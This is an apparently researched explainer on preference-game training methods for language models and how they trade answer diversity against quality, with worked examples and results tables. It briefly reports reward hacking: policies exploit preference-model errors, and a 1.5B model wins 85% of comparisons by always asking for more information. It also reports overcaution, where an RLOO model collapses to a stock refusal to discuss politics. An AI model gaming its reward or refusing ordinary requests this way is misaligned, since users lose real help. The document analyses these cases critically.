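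COMAL, short for "convergent meta-algorithm", aims for last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. It solves a regularised game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. Each game is stable, but the pull towards the original model weakens each round. Magnetic Preference Optimization also updates its reference this way, and Tang and colleagues point out that this makes it behave like unregularised self-play with several updates per round.

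The effect on diversity follows from the equilibrium formula. In the 60/40 example with τ = 0.1, the first round starts from an even split and gives A 73%. When each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, A's share rises to 88% in the second round, 95% in the third and 99% in the fifth. In the cycle with the 80/10/10 reference, the first two rounds give 63/7/30 and 36/10/54, and later rounds approach one third each. COMAL's stronger guarantee helps diversity if the unregularised equilibrium is mixed, but if there is a Condorcet winner, it means that training reliably collapses to that one answer.

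### Training with more than two players

Wu and colleagues extend the average-iterate guarantee to any number of players in the game where each player's reward is its average win rate against the others. If all players share one preference model, the average policy after T updates is within about 1/√T of an equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues' ideal update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' policies and favours responses with a high average win rate. If all players start from the same model, they stay identical, and the geometric mean is just the current policy. The update is then the same as the two-player one from the beginning of this section, however many players there are, and in the 60/40 example the model ends up always answering A. Wu and colleagues argue that the update prevents premature collapse because no probability ever reaches zero. As with the similar guarantee for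 RLHF, a response's probability can still become too small to matter.

When each player has its own preference model, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Wu and colleagues state that their convergence guarantee does not cover this case.

Cai and Zheng's game, in which a response must beat all the others at once, raises a different difficulty. With two players, facing an opponent's past policies one after another is equivalent to facing their average, because the payoff is linear in the opponent's policy. This fails with three players. Suppose both opponents answered A in half of the rounds and both answered B in the other half. The third player never faced one A and one B together, but two opponents drawing independently from their average policies would produce that combination half the time. A policy that did well against the history might therefore do badly against the average.

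The two-player formulation by Charikar and colleagues, in which one player gets k draws and the other gets one, may avoid this problem. Standard methods for two-player games apply to it in principle, and their average strategies converge. But because the two players have different roles, the developer must train a separate rival model.

### Regularised self-play in experiments

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of a penalty directly. Their method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO), adds a penalty to SPPO's loss and leaves the rest unchanged, so a developer can swap one penalty for another. They tried three:

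- Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the penalty in standard RLHF.
- Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows large when the policy drops something the reference would give.
- Chi-squared divergence punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than reverse KL does.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts in total, with five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the responses. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and computed self-BLEU on the first 200 tokens. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the responses share, so a lower score means more variety. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length.

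| Penalty | Win rate after round 3 | Self-BLEU after round 1 | Self-BLEU after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.747 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.747 | 0.714 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.745 | 0.739 |

Every penalised version in the table had a higher win rate and more varied answers than SPPO. Reverse KL also raised the win rate with other starting models, from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2-2B. Reducing the forward part of the combined penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered Mistral's win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties on the same benchmark they used to report the results, which may favour the regularised versions.

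Much of the improvement may come from avoiding over-optimisation, where a policy exploits the preference model's errors. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, its win rate peaked at 29.2% in round three and fell to 24.5% by the end, while its responses almost doubled in length. A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model limits over-optimisation.

The diversity result is one of the few measurements of what regularisation does in a preference game, but self-BLEU falls even when responses say the same thing in different words. The comparison also lacks a score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether the penalty preserved existing variety or training added more.

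Tang and colleagues suggest that reverse KL helped because the reference model already spreads its probability over several kinds of response. That could explain why training preserves diversity, but it is less clear why diversity rises between the first round and the third, since the policy starts at the reference model and the penalty only pulls it back there.

In a small artificial example, several regions of a two-dimensional space had equally high rewards, and the reference policy was uniform. Self-play without a regularisation penalty converged to a single point, while the regularised version kept choosing from several regions. When rewards are exactly tied, even a weak pull towards a broad reference policy can decide the outcome.

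### The multi-player experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table gives their main results for the version where all players share one source of preferences. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
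| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| Multi-player method | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

The lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is small but held up across three runs, with averages of 57.2% and 56.2% and standard deviations below 0.1 points. Adding a third player raised the score from 54.3% to 57.3%, and a fourth added only 0.15 points.

None of the reported results measures output diversity. The benchmarks measure answer quality, so a model that always gave the same good answer to a given prompt could score just as well. The paper's claim of better coverage of diverse preferences therefore has no direct experimental support.

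The set-up would also have made such an effect hard to find. The preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response on its own, so they contain no cycles that would lead the game's solution to mix different responses.

The extra players also don't compete in the way the name suggests, because the current policy generates both responses in every training pair. The "opponents" are earlier checkpoints whose log-probabilities enter the loss as a weighted average, much as the reference model enters Nash-MD's mixture. Each added player is therefore another anchor. More anchors could steady training, which would fit the higher scores, but they don't reward the model for giving an answer that the others missed.

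Another version of the method gives each of three players its own reward model and produces three trained policies. Their AlpacaEval scores were 57.6%, 56.0% and 59.6%. A developer could offer users one response from each policy, and the responses might differ in useful ways if the reward models gave high scores to different kinds of answer. Wu and colleagues evaluated the policies separately and did not test this.

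### Use in practice

Developers can try several of these methods without writing the code themselves. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, has included a trainer for Nash-MD since 2024. Tang and colleagues have released their code, as have Wu and colleagues, and the SPPO team has released its code and a trained model.

These tools make it possible to train with a preference game, but they don't show how widely companies do so. The DNO, RSPO and multi-player experiments were run to test the methods, on models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how commercial assistants are trained. AI models made the comparisons in all three projects, so the experiments don't show how these games behave when the disagreements in the data come from people.

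## What does diversity cost in answer quality?

The cost depends on the measure of quality. Three measures matter for preference games:

- The win rate of one answer is how often a single response beats a rival's single response. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval report this.
- The worst-case win rate of the best of k answers is how often a user prefers one of the model's k responses to a single response from the strongest rival. The k/(k+1) guarantee from the section on multi-player games concerns this measure.
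- The average benefit to users is how much people gain from the k responses. In the 60/40 example, the share of users who find their favourite is a simple version of it.

### Three measures, three rankings

The table compares three policies in the 60/40 example. The last two measures use two samples. The figures are calculations that assume two groups with firm preferences and fair tie-breaking.

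| Policy | One answer against always-A | Two answers against the strongest rival | Users who find their favourite in two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| A 80%, B 20% | 48% | 67% | 72% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 46% | 64% | 76% |

Each policy is the best of the three on one measure. The 80/20 policy's win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, because a single A response ties with the rival's A and a single B response beats it 40% of the time.

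Two samples are both A 64% of the time, one of each 32% of the time, and both B 4% of the time. Suppose the rival answers A. If both samples are A, the user picks among three identical answers and the model wins two times in three. If the samples differ, the model gets the 40% who prefer B and half of the 60% who prefer A, or 70% in total. If both are B, it gets 40%. The average is

0.64 × 2/3 + 0.32 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.667.

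If the rival answers B instead, the three cases give 60%, 80% and two thirds, and the average is again 66.7%. The 60/40 policy wins 71% of the time against B and 64% against A. A policy that always answers A does worst against B, which 40% of people prefer.

The last column is the share of people who find their favourite in two samples. People who prefer A miss it only when both samples are B, and people who prefer B miss it only when both are A, so the share is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.72.

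The 60/40 split is the best possible policy on this last measure only with two samples. For k samples, the best odds of A to B are 1.5^(1/(k − 1)), which gives a 55/45 split at k = 3 and approaches an even split as k increases.

Variety lowers a policy's win rate least where people disagree most. Moving 20% of a policy's answers from A to B lowers its win rate in single-answer comparisons with a policy that always answers A by 2 percentage points when 60% of people prefer A, but by 9 points when 95% do.

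The last column also weights all users' gains equally. If people who prefer B gained twice as much from finding it as the others gain from finding A, the best two-sample policy would give A only 43% of the time. Pairwise comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly, so preference data can't show whether the gains are equal. The measure leaves out the effort of reading a second answer, too.

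### Showing fewer answers than planned

A developer may train a policy for several samples and then show users only one. Cai and Zheng prove a guarantee for this case. If a policy wins at least k/(k+1) of the time with k samples, then with ℓ samples it wins at least

min(k, ℓ)/(k+1)

of the time. One sample from a policy trained for k = 2 is therefore guaranteed to win only a third of the time, while one sample from an NLHF policy is guaranteed to win half the time.

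The proof uses diminishing returns: an extra sample helps most when there are few others, so the average gain shrinks with each sample. The first ℓ of k samples therefore provide at least ℓ/k of the total win rate. Since the total is k/(k+1), that share is at least ℓ/(k+1). Taking more than k samples can't lower the win rate, but it won't raise it if the policy always gives the same answer.

For people with fixed rankings, a calculation that is not in the paper gives a better bound. Suppose one sample loses to the rival with probability z for a particular user. Two independent samples then both lose with probability z². The guarantee for k = 2 means z² averages at most 1/3 across users, so z averages at most √(1/3), or 0.577. One sample therefore wins at least 42% of the time. For general k, one sample wins with probability at least 1 − (k+1)^(−1/k). The same argument applies to the Plackett-Luce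 model.

The next table compares both bounds with the actual result in the 60/40 example, where the policy is the equilibrium of the game with k + 1 players under fair tie-breaking.

| Policy trained for | Cai and Zheng's guarantee for one sample | Bound from the calculation above | Worst case in the 60/40 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| k = 2 | 33% | 42% | 48% |
| k = 3 | 25% | 37% | 47% |
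| k = 5 | 17% | 30% | 46% |
| k = 10 | 9% | 21% | 46% |

The loss can be larger when the game removes a compromise answer. In the earlier example with two opposed groups and a middle answer B, the policy for k = 2 gives only A and C, and a single sample from it loses to B 55% of the time, still well below the theorem's limit of two thirds.

Showing users more answers than planned also works less well than training the policy for that number. If users see five samples from the 80/20 policy, 87% of them find their favourite, compared with 96% under the policy trained for five.

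### Questions with one correct answer

On a factual question, nobody who knows the answer prefers a wrong one. When a model's most likely answer is correct, variety can only lower its accuracy. A model that gives the correct answer 80% of the time and spreads the rest over alternatives is less accurate than one that always gives the correct answer. Even if it draws two samples and a perfect checker picks between them, its accuracy rises only to 96%.

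Variety helps when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose synthetic geometry solves 60 of 100 problems and coordinates solve the other 40. A model that always uses synthetic geometry solves 60 however many attempts it gets. A model that chooses synthetic geometry 60% of the time, and coordinates otherwise, solves 52 on average with one attempt. With two attempts and a perfect checker to pick the better one, it solves 76. The calculation is the same as in the first table, with problems in place of users. Without a checker, picking one of the two attempts at random gives 52 again.

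Experiments on mathematics show a similar crossover. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to entropy. Each model produced 128 solutions to each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, the more varied models did worse than DPO with few attempts but overtook it as the number of attempts grew. When the best of 128 attempts counted, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% on the hard GSM8K problems, and beat DPO sampled at a higher temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128.

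The hard GSM8K group contained only problems that a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve. It was a subset of the 200 problems, so a few of them may account for much of the lead.

On multiple-choice tests, a flatter distribution need not reduce accuracy if the system reports its most likely answer, because flattening the distribution evenly doesn't change which answer that is. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Soft Preference Learning with a slightly raised entropy weight was more accurate than DPO and better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. Accuracy falls when the system draws its answer at random from the flatter distribution.

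### A leader and a follower

The games so far either have players move at the same time or draw several samples independently. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lets one policy answer after seeing the other's answer. The Leader produces a response y, and the Follower reads the prompt and y before producing y′. The Leader's payoff is P(y ≻ y′), which the Follower tries to minimize. Economists call a game with this move order a Stackelberg game.

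Without a KL penalty, the Follower's best strategy is to give whichever response beats y by the most. The Leader therefore chooses the response whose worst matchup is least bad:

max_y min_y′ P(y ≻ y′).

Neither player gains by randomising, so there is always a solution in which both give a fixed response. Pásztor and colleagues prove that when each player has a KL penalty, there is exactly one solution, in which each policy reweights its reference model as in RLHF.

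In the three-way cycle, for example, the Leader gives any of the three answers, and the Follower replies with the one that beats it. The Follower then responds to its own reply with the remaining answer, so a user who wants A is certain to see it within three responses. With independent samples from the NLHF policy, the chance of seeing A is 56% after two samples and 70% after three.

This advantage depends on the cycle. In the 60/40 example, the Leader answers A because A never does worse than a tie. The Follower's best reply is also A, since B would win only 40% of the time. The 40% who prefer B never see B, however often the user asks for an improvement. A KL penalty would give B some probability, but according to the formula, that probability is practically zero at 0.001, the coefficient that worked best in the experiments.

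The Leader can also open with an answer that loses to every alternative. In the earlier example, A, B and C form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and D loses to each of them by 49% to 51%. In its worst matchup, each answer in the cycle gets one third of the preferences, while D gets 49%, so the Leader chooses D.

### Comparison with Nash-MD and RLOO

Pásztor and colleagues use one language model for both roles. As the Follower, the model receives the conversation so far and an instruction to improve the previous answer. Training updates both roles together but gives the Follower's part of the loss more weight, usually five times as much.

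They compared this method with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a common algorithm for RLHF. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for 1,000 steps on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated on five attributes. The table gives average win rates, measured with the preference model used in training.

| Response | Against starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
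|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader and Nash-MD performed equally well. The Follower beat both, but each of its responses takes two generations. A second generation does not help by itself. When Nash-MD's model revised its own answers, the revisions beat the originals 49% of the time. The Follower's revisions of Nash-MD's answers beat the originals 60% of the time, although it had never trained on those answers.

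The advantage shrank as model size increased. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Leader won 38% of comparisons with Nash-MD, and the Follower won 51%. With 3 billion parameters, the Leader won 36% and the Follower 49%. At those sizes, two generations from the new method were about as good as one from Nash-MD. The Leader was still improving when training on the largest of these models stopped, so longer runs might narrow the gap.

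In a separate run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the drawback was instead weaker instruction-following. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 9% for the starting model, 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. But on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, the Follower scored 62% and the Leader 72%. The starting model's IFEval score also fell from 67% to 60% when it used the Follower's prompt, which suggests that revising an answer can lose some of the original instructions. This run did not include Nash-MD.

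### Balance between annotators

In the same project, Pásztor and colleagues directly measure how rankings change with the number of samples. They treat the five attributes in HelpSteer2 as imaginary annotators. A separate reward model scores each attribute, and the preference probability is the share of attributes on which one response scores at least as well as the other. Higher scores count as better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and lower scores for complexity and verbosity.

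They then let each annotator pick the best of N responses from a trained model and compared it with the best of N from the starting model. RLOO and Nash-MD drew independent samples. The new method used the Leader for its first response and the Follower for each later one. Each cell gives the win rate with one response, then with five.

| Attribute | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader and Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
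| Coherence | 52.1% → 16.4% | 73.1% → 76.0% | 77.8% → 87.3% |
| Complexity | 89.2% → 75.4% | 76.1% → 72.7% | 71.4% → 59.2% |
| Correctness | 38.8% → 7.0% | 63.3% → 61.5% | 67.0% → 80.3% |
| Helpfulness | 32.2% → 3.6% | 64.5% → 63.8% | 69.2% → 79.1% |
| Verbosity | 84.6% → 66.9% | 85.8% → 85.2% | 83.3% → 76.5% |
| Average | 59.4% → 33.8% | 72.6% → 71.8% | 73.8% → 76.5% |

RLOO beats the starting model when each gives one response, so a benchmark that compares single answers would count it as an improvement, but it loses badly when each gives five. The RLOO model had collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics, which is short and simple enough to please two of the five annotators. Sampling more responses gave the starting model new chances, while the RLOO model repeated the same refusal.

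Nash-MD kept its lead over the starting model but gained nothing from extra samples. The Leader and Follower gained on three attributes and lost on the other two. Pásztor and colleagues conclude that their method gives a more balanced policy that suits a wider range of annotators. The figures support this for a single response, where the method's win rates range from 67% to 83% and Nash-MD's from 63% to 86%. With five responses, the new method has the higher average and helps most annotators more, but it is less balanced. Its win rates range from 59% to 87%, compared with 62% to 85% for Nash-MD, so its least satisfied annotator does slightly worse.

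Five attributes are also a poor substitute for five people, because a person who cares about correctness usually cares about helpfulness too, and few readers want the simplest possible answer regardless of content. The attribute models matched held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. Among 20 responses to each prompt, the combined preferences contained at least one cycle for 57% of prompts, but some of these cycles may come from the models' prediction errors.

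A model can also achieve a high win rate with poor answers. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where both roles had equal weight in the loss, the Leader and Follower each beat the starting model 85% of the time by answering every prompt with a short request for more information. These requests differed only in wording, so a diversity score based on wording would not have revealed the problem either.

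### An entropy bonus

Developers can also seek diversity directly. Soft Preference Learning, the method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, splits the KL penalty into two parts. The policy maximises its average reward plus α times its entropy, minus β times its cross-entropy with the reference model. The cross-entropy is large when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The best policy follows the formula from the section on auxiliary distributions, with α in place of λ + β.

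For a fixed β, the Soft Preference Learning policy is the RLHF policy with every probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled to add up to one. The ratio α/β therefore acts like a sampling temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token, and small errors accumulate. If it raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.01% to 0.1%, the share of 200-token responses with at least one such token rises from 2% to 18%. The paper's example prompt requested a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, and DPO kept writing about a Dr Amelia and her father. At an ordinary temperature of 1.4, one of the stories turned into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 varied the names and relatives with far fewer such errors.

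The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. It measured quality by Arena-Hard win rate, by the score of a separate reward model and by closeness to the reference model. It measured diversity across 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, using numerical representations of their meaning and GPT-4o-mini's judgements of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat three refinements of temperature sampling that exclude unlikely tokens.

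Quality still fell as α rose. With a uniform reference model, α = 1 would reproduce people's preferences exactly, but the paper reports that values between β and 1 worked best. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a good and a bad answer are equally likely in the reference model and 73% of people prefer the good one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The trained policy then gives the bad answer less than 0.01% of the time at α = 0.1, 0.7% at α = 0.2 and 27% at α = 1. A policy that matches raters' preferences also reproduces their mistakes. In HH-RLHF, raters disagree 37% of the time, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this to random error. If that is right, favouring the majority partly removes noise, but it removes minority views where the disagreement reflects real differences in taste.

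### Choosing rarer examples

Changing the training pairs is another option. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and alter how developers choose the winning and losing responses. The method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top score in one group and responses near the bottom in another. A threshold ρ sets how near, as a percentage of the range of scores.
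3. Take the rarest response in the top group as the winner and the most common one in the bottom group as the loser.
4. Train the model on these pairs.

If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any response above 7 can be the preferred one in a pair, and any below 3 can be the rejected one. At ρ = 0, the pairs are the same as in ordinary DPO. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another language model as a judge.

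In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random personas, each with a name, a city and an occupation. They measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs. When training drew fresh samples at each step, diversity averaged 54.1% across the three attributes with DivPO and 8.5% with DPO, and the reward model scored both about equally. The abstract reports this as a 45.6% increase in diversity, but that is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's average was more than six times DPO's.

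The untrained model's score of 24.1% is hard to compare with the others because only 46% of its outputs were valid, and the share of distinct values tends to fall as the number of valid outputs grows. It produced about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, while DPO trained on a fixed set of samples produced about 2,000 despite its lower score of 20.4%. The DivPO model was also trained and tested on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show whether its ability to vary answers carries over to other prompts.

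In a test on unseen prompts, models wrote five keywords for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, the model trained with DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama model then wrote full stories from the keywords.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words in 16 stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
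| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

By this stage, the gain in distinct words over DPO at ρ = 30% had shrunk to 15%, and the reward was 2.3% lower. Percentage drops in reward are hard to interpret as losses in quality, because a reward score has no natural zero. Counting distinct words also doesn't measure whether the plots differ.

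### Setting a limit on the loss

With an entropy bonus, a developer sets the weight on diversity and finds out afterwards how much quality was lost. With quality-constrained entropy maximisation, the developer instead chooses a minimum average reward, and the method looks for the most varied policy that meets it. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/μ), where μ rises until the average reward falls to that minimum.

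The method differs from an entropy bonus in how it behaves across prompts. Suppose the average reward on each prompt may fall up to 0.08 below the best possible. In the 60/40 example, where the reward gap is 0.41, B can appear up to 20% of the time. With a 95/5 split, the gap is 2.94 and B can appear only up to 3% of the time. If the floor instead applies to the average over all prompts, every prompt has the same μ, and the method becomes an entropy bonus with one fixed weight. With either floor, the method needs some pull towards the reference model to avoid gibberish when the responses are strings, as Xiao and colleagues' method did.

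### Comparing the targets

The next table compares the target policies of the games and the other methods, not policies produced by training. Each cell gives the result for a 60/40 split, then for a 95/5 split. The reference model is uniform, and ties are broken fairly. The last row represents methods designed to make all good answers equally likely, and it assumes that both answers count as good. These methods include DivPO and the adjusted reward of GX-Chen and colleagues, which cancels the reference model's preference among answers above a quality threshold.

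| Target | A's share | One-answer win rate against always-A | Favourite found in two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, no penalty | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 95% |
| Three-player game | 80% / 100% | 48% / 50% | 72% / 95% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 98% / over 99.9% | 49.8% / 50% | 61% / 95% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.2 | 88% / over 99.9% | 48.8% / 50% | 68% / 95% |
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 60% / 95% | 46% / 47.8% | 76% / 95% |
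| Equal shares for good answers | 50% / 50% | 45% / 27.5% | 75% / 75% |

Giving answers equal shares works well when they have similar support and badly when one is much less popular, so how well these methods work depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The other targets take the size of the majority into account.

An entropy bonus can also approximate the three-player game's results. At α = 0.29, it gives the same 80/20 policy in the 60/40 example. With a 55/45 split, the bonus gives A 67% of the time and the game gives A 65%. With a 70/30 split, the shares are 95% and 100%. For two answers and a uniform reference model, one extra term in the objective therefore achieves much of what the game does. The two methods differ when majorities form a cycle, when minority support doesn't show up in pairwise comparisons, or when the reference model favors one answer. If the reference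 gives A 90% of the time and β = 0.1, A's share under the entropy bonus rises from 80% to 89%, while a game without a penalty is unaffected.

### Which methods have met in experiments?

The experiments do not show which approach gives more diversity for the same loss of quality, because none of them compares a preference game with a method designed for diversity, or the entropy bonus with DivPO. Pásztor and colleagues tested their game against RLHF and another game. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tested its entropy bonus against DPO with various sampling methods, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO against DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. RSPO increased word variety relative to self-play without a penalty.

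*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* says that game-based methods such as NLHF can also represent groups proportionally under some conditions, but that they need complicated training and that nobody had studied their effect on varied language or problem solving. The conditions for proportionality are narrow, as the 60/40 example shows. There is a stronger case that the multi-player game represents groups proportionally, but Cai and Zheng have not measured whether it lowers a language model's answer quality.
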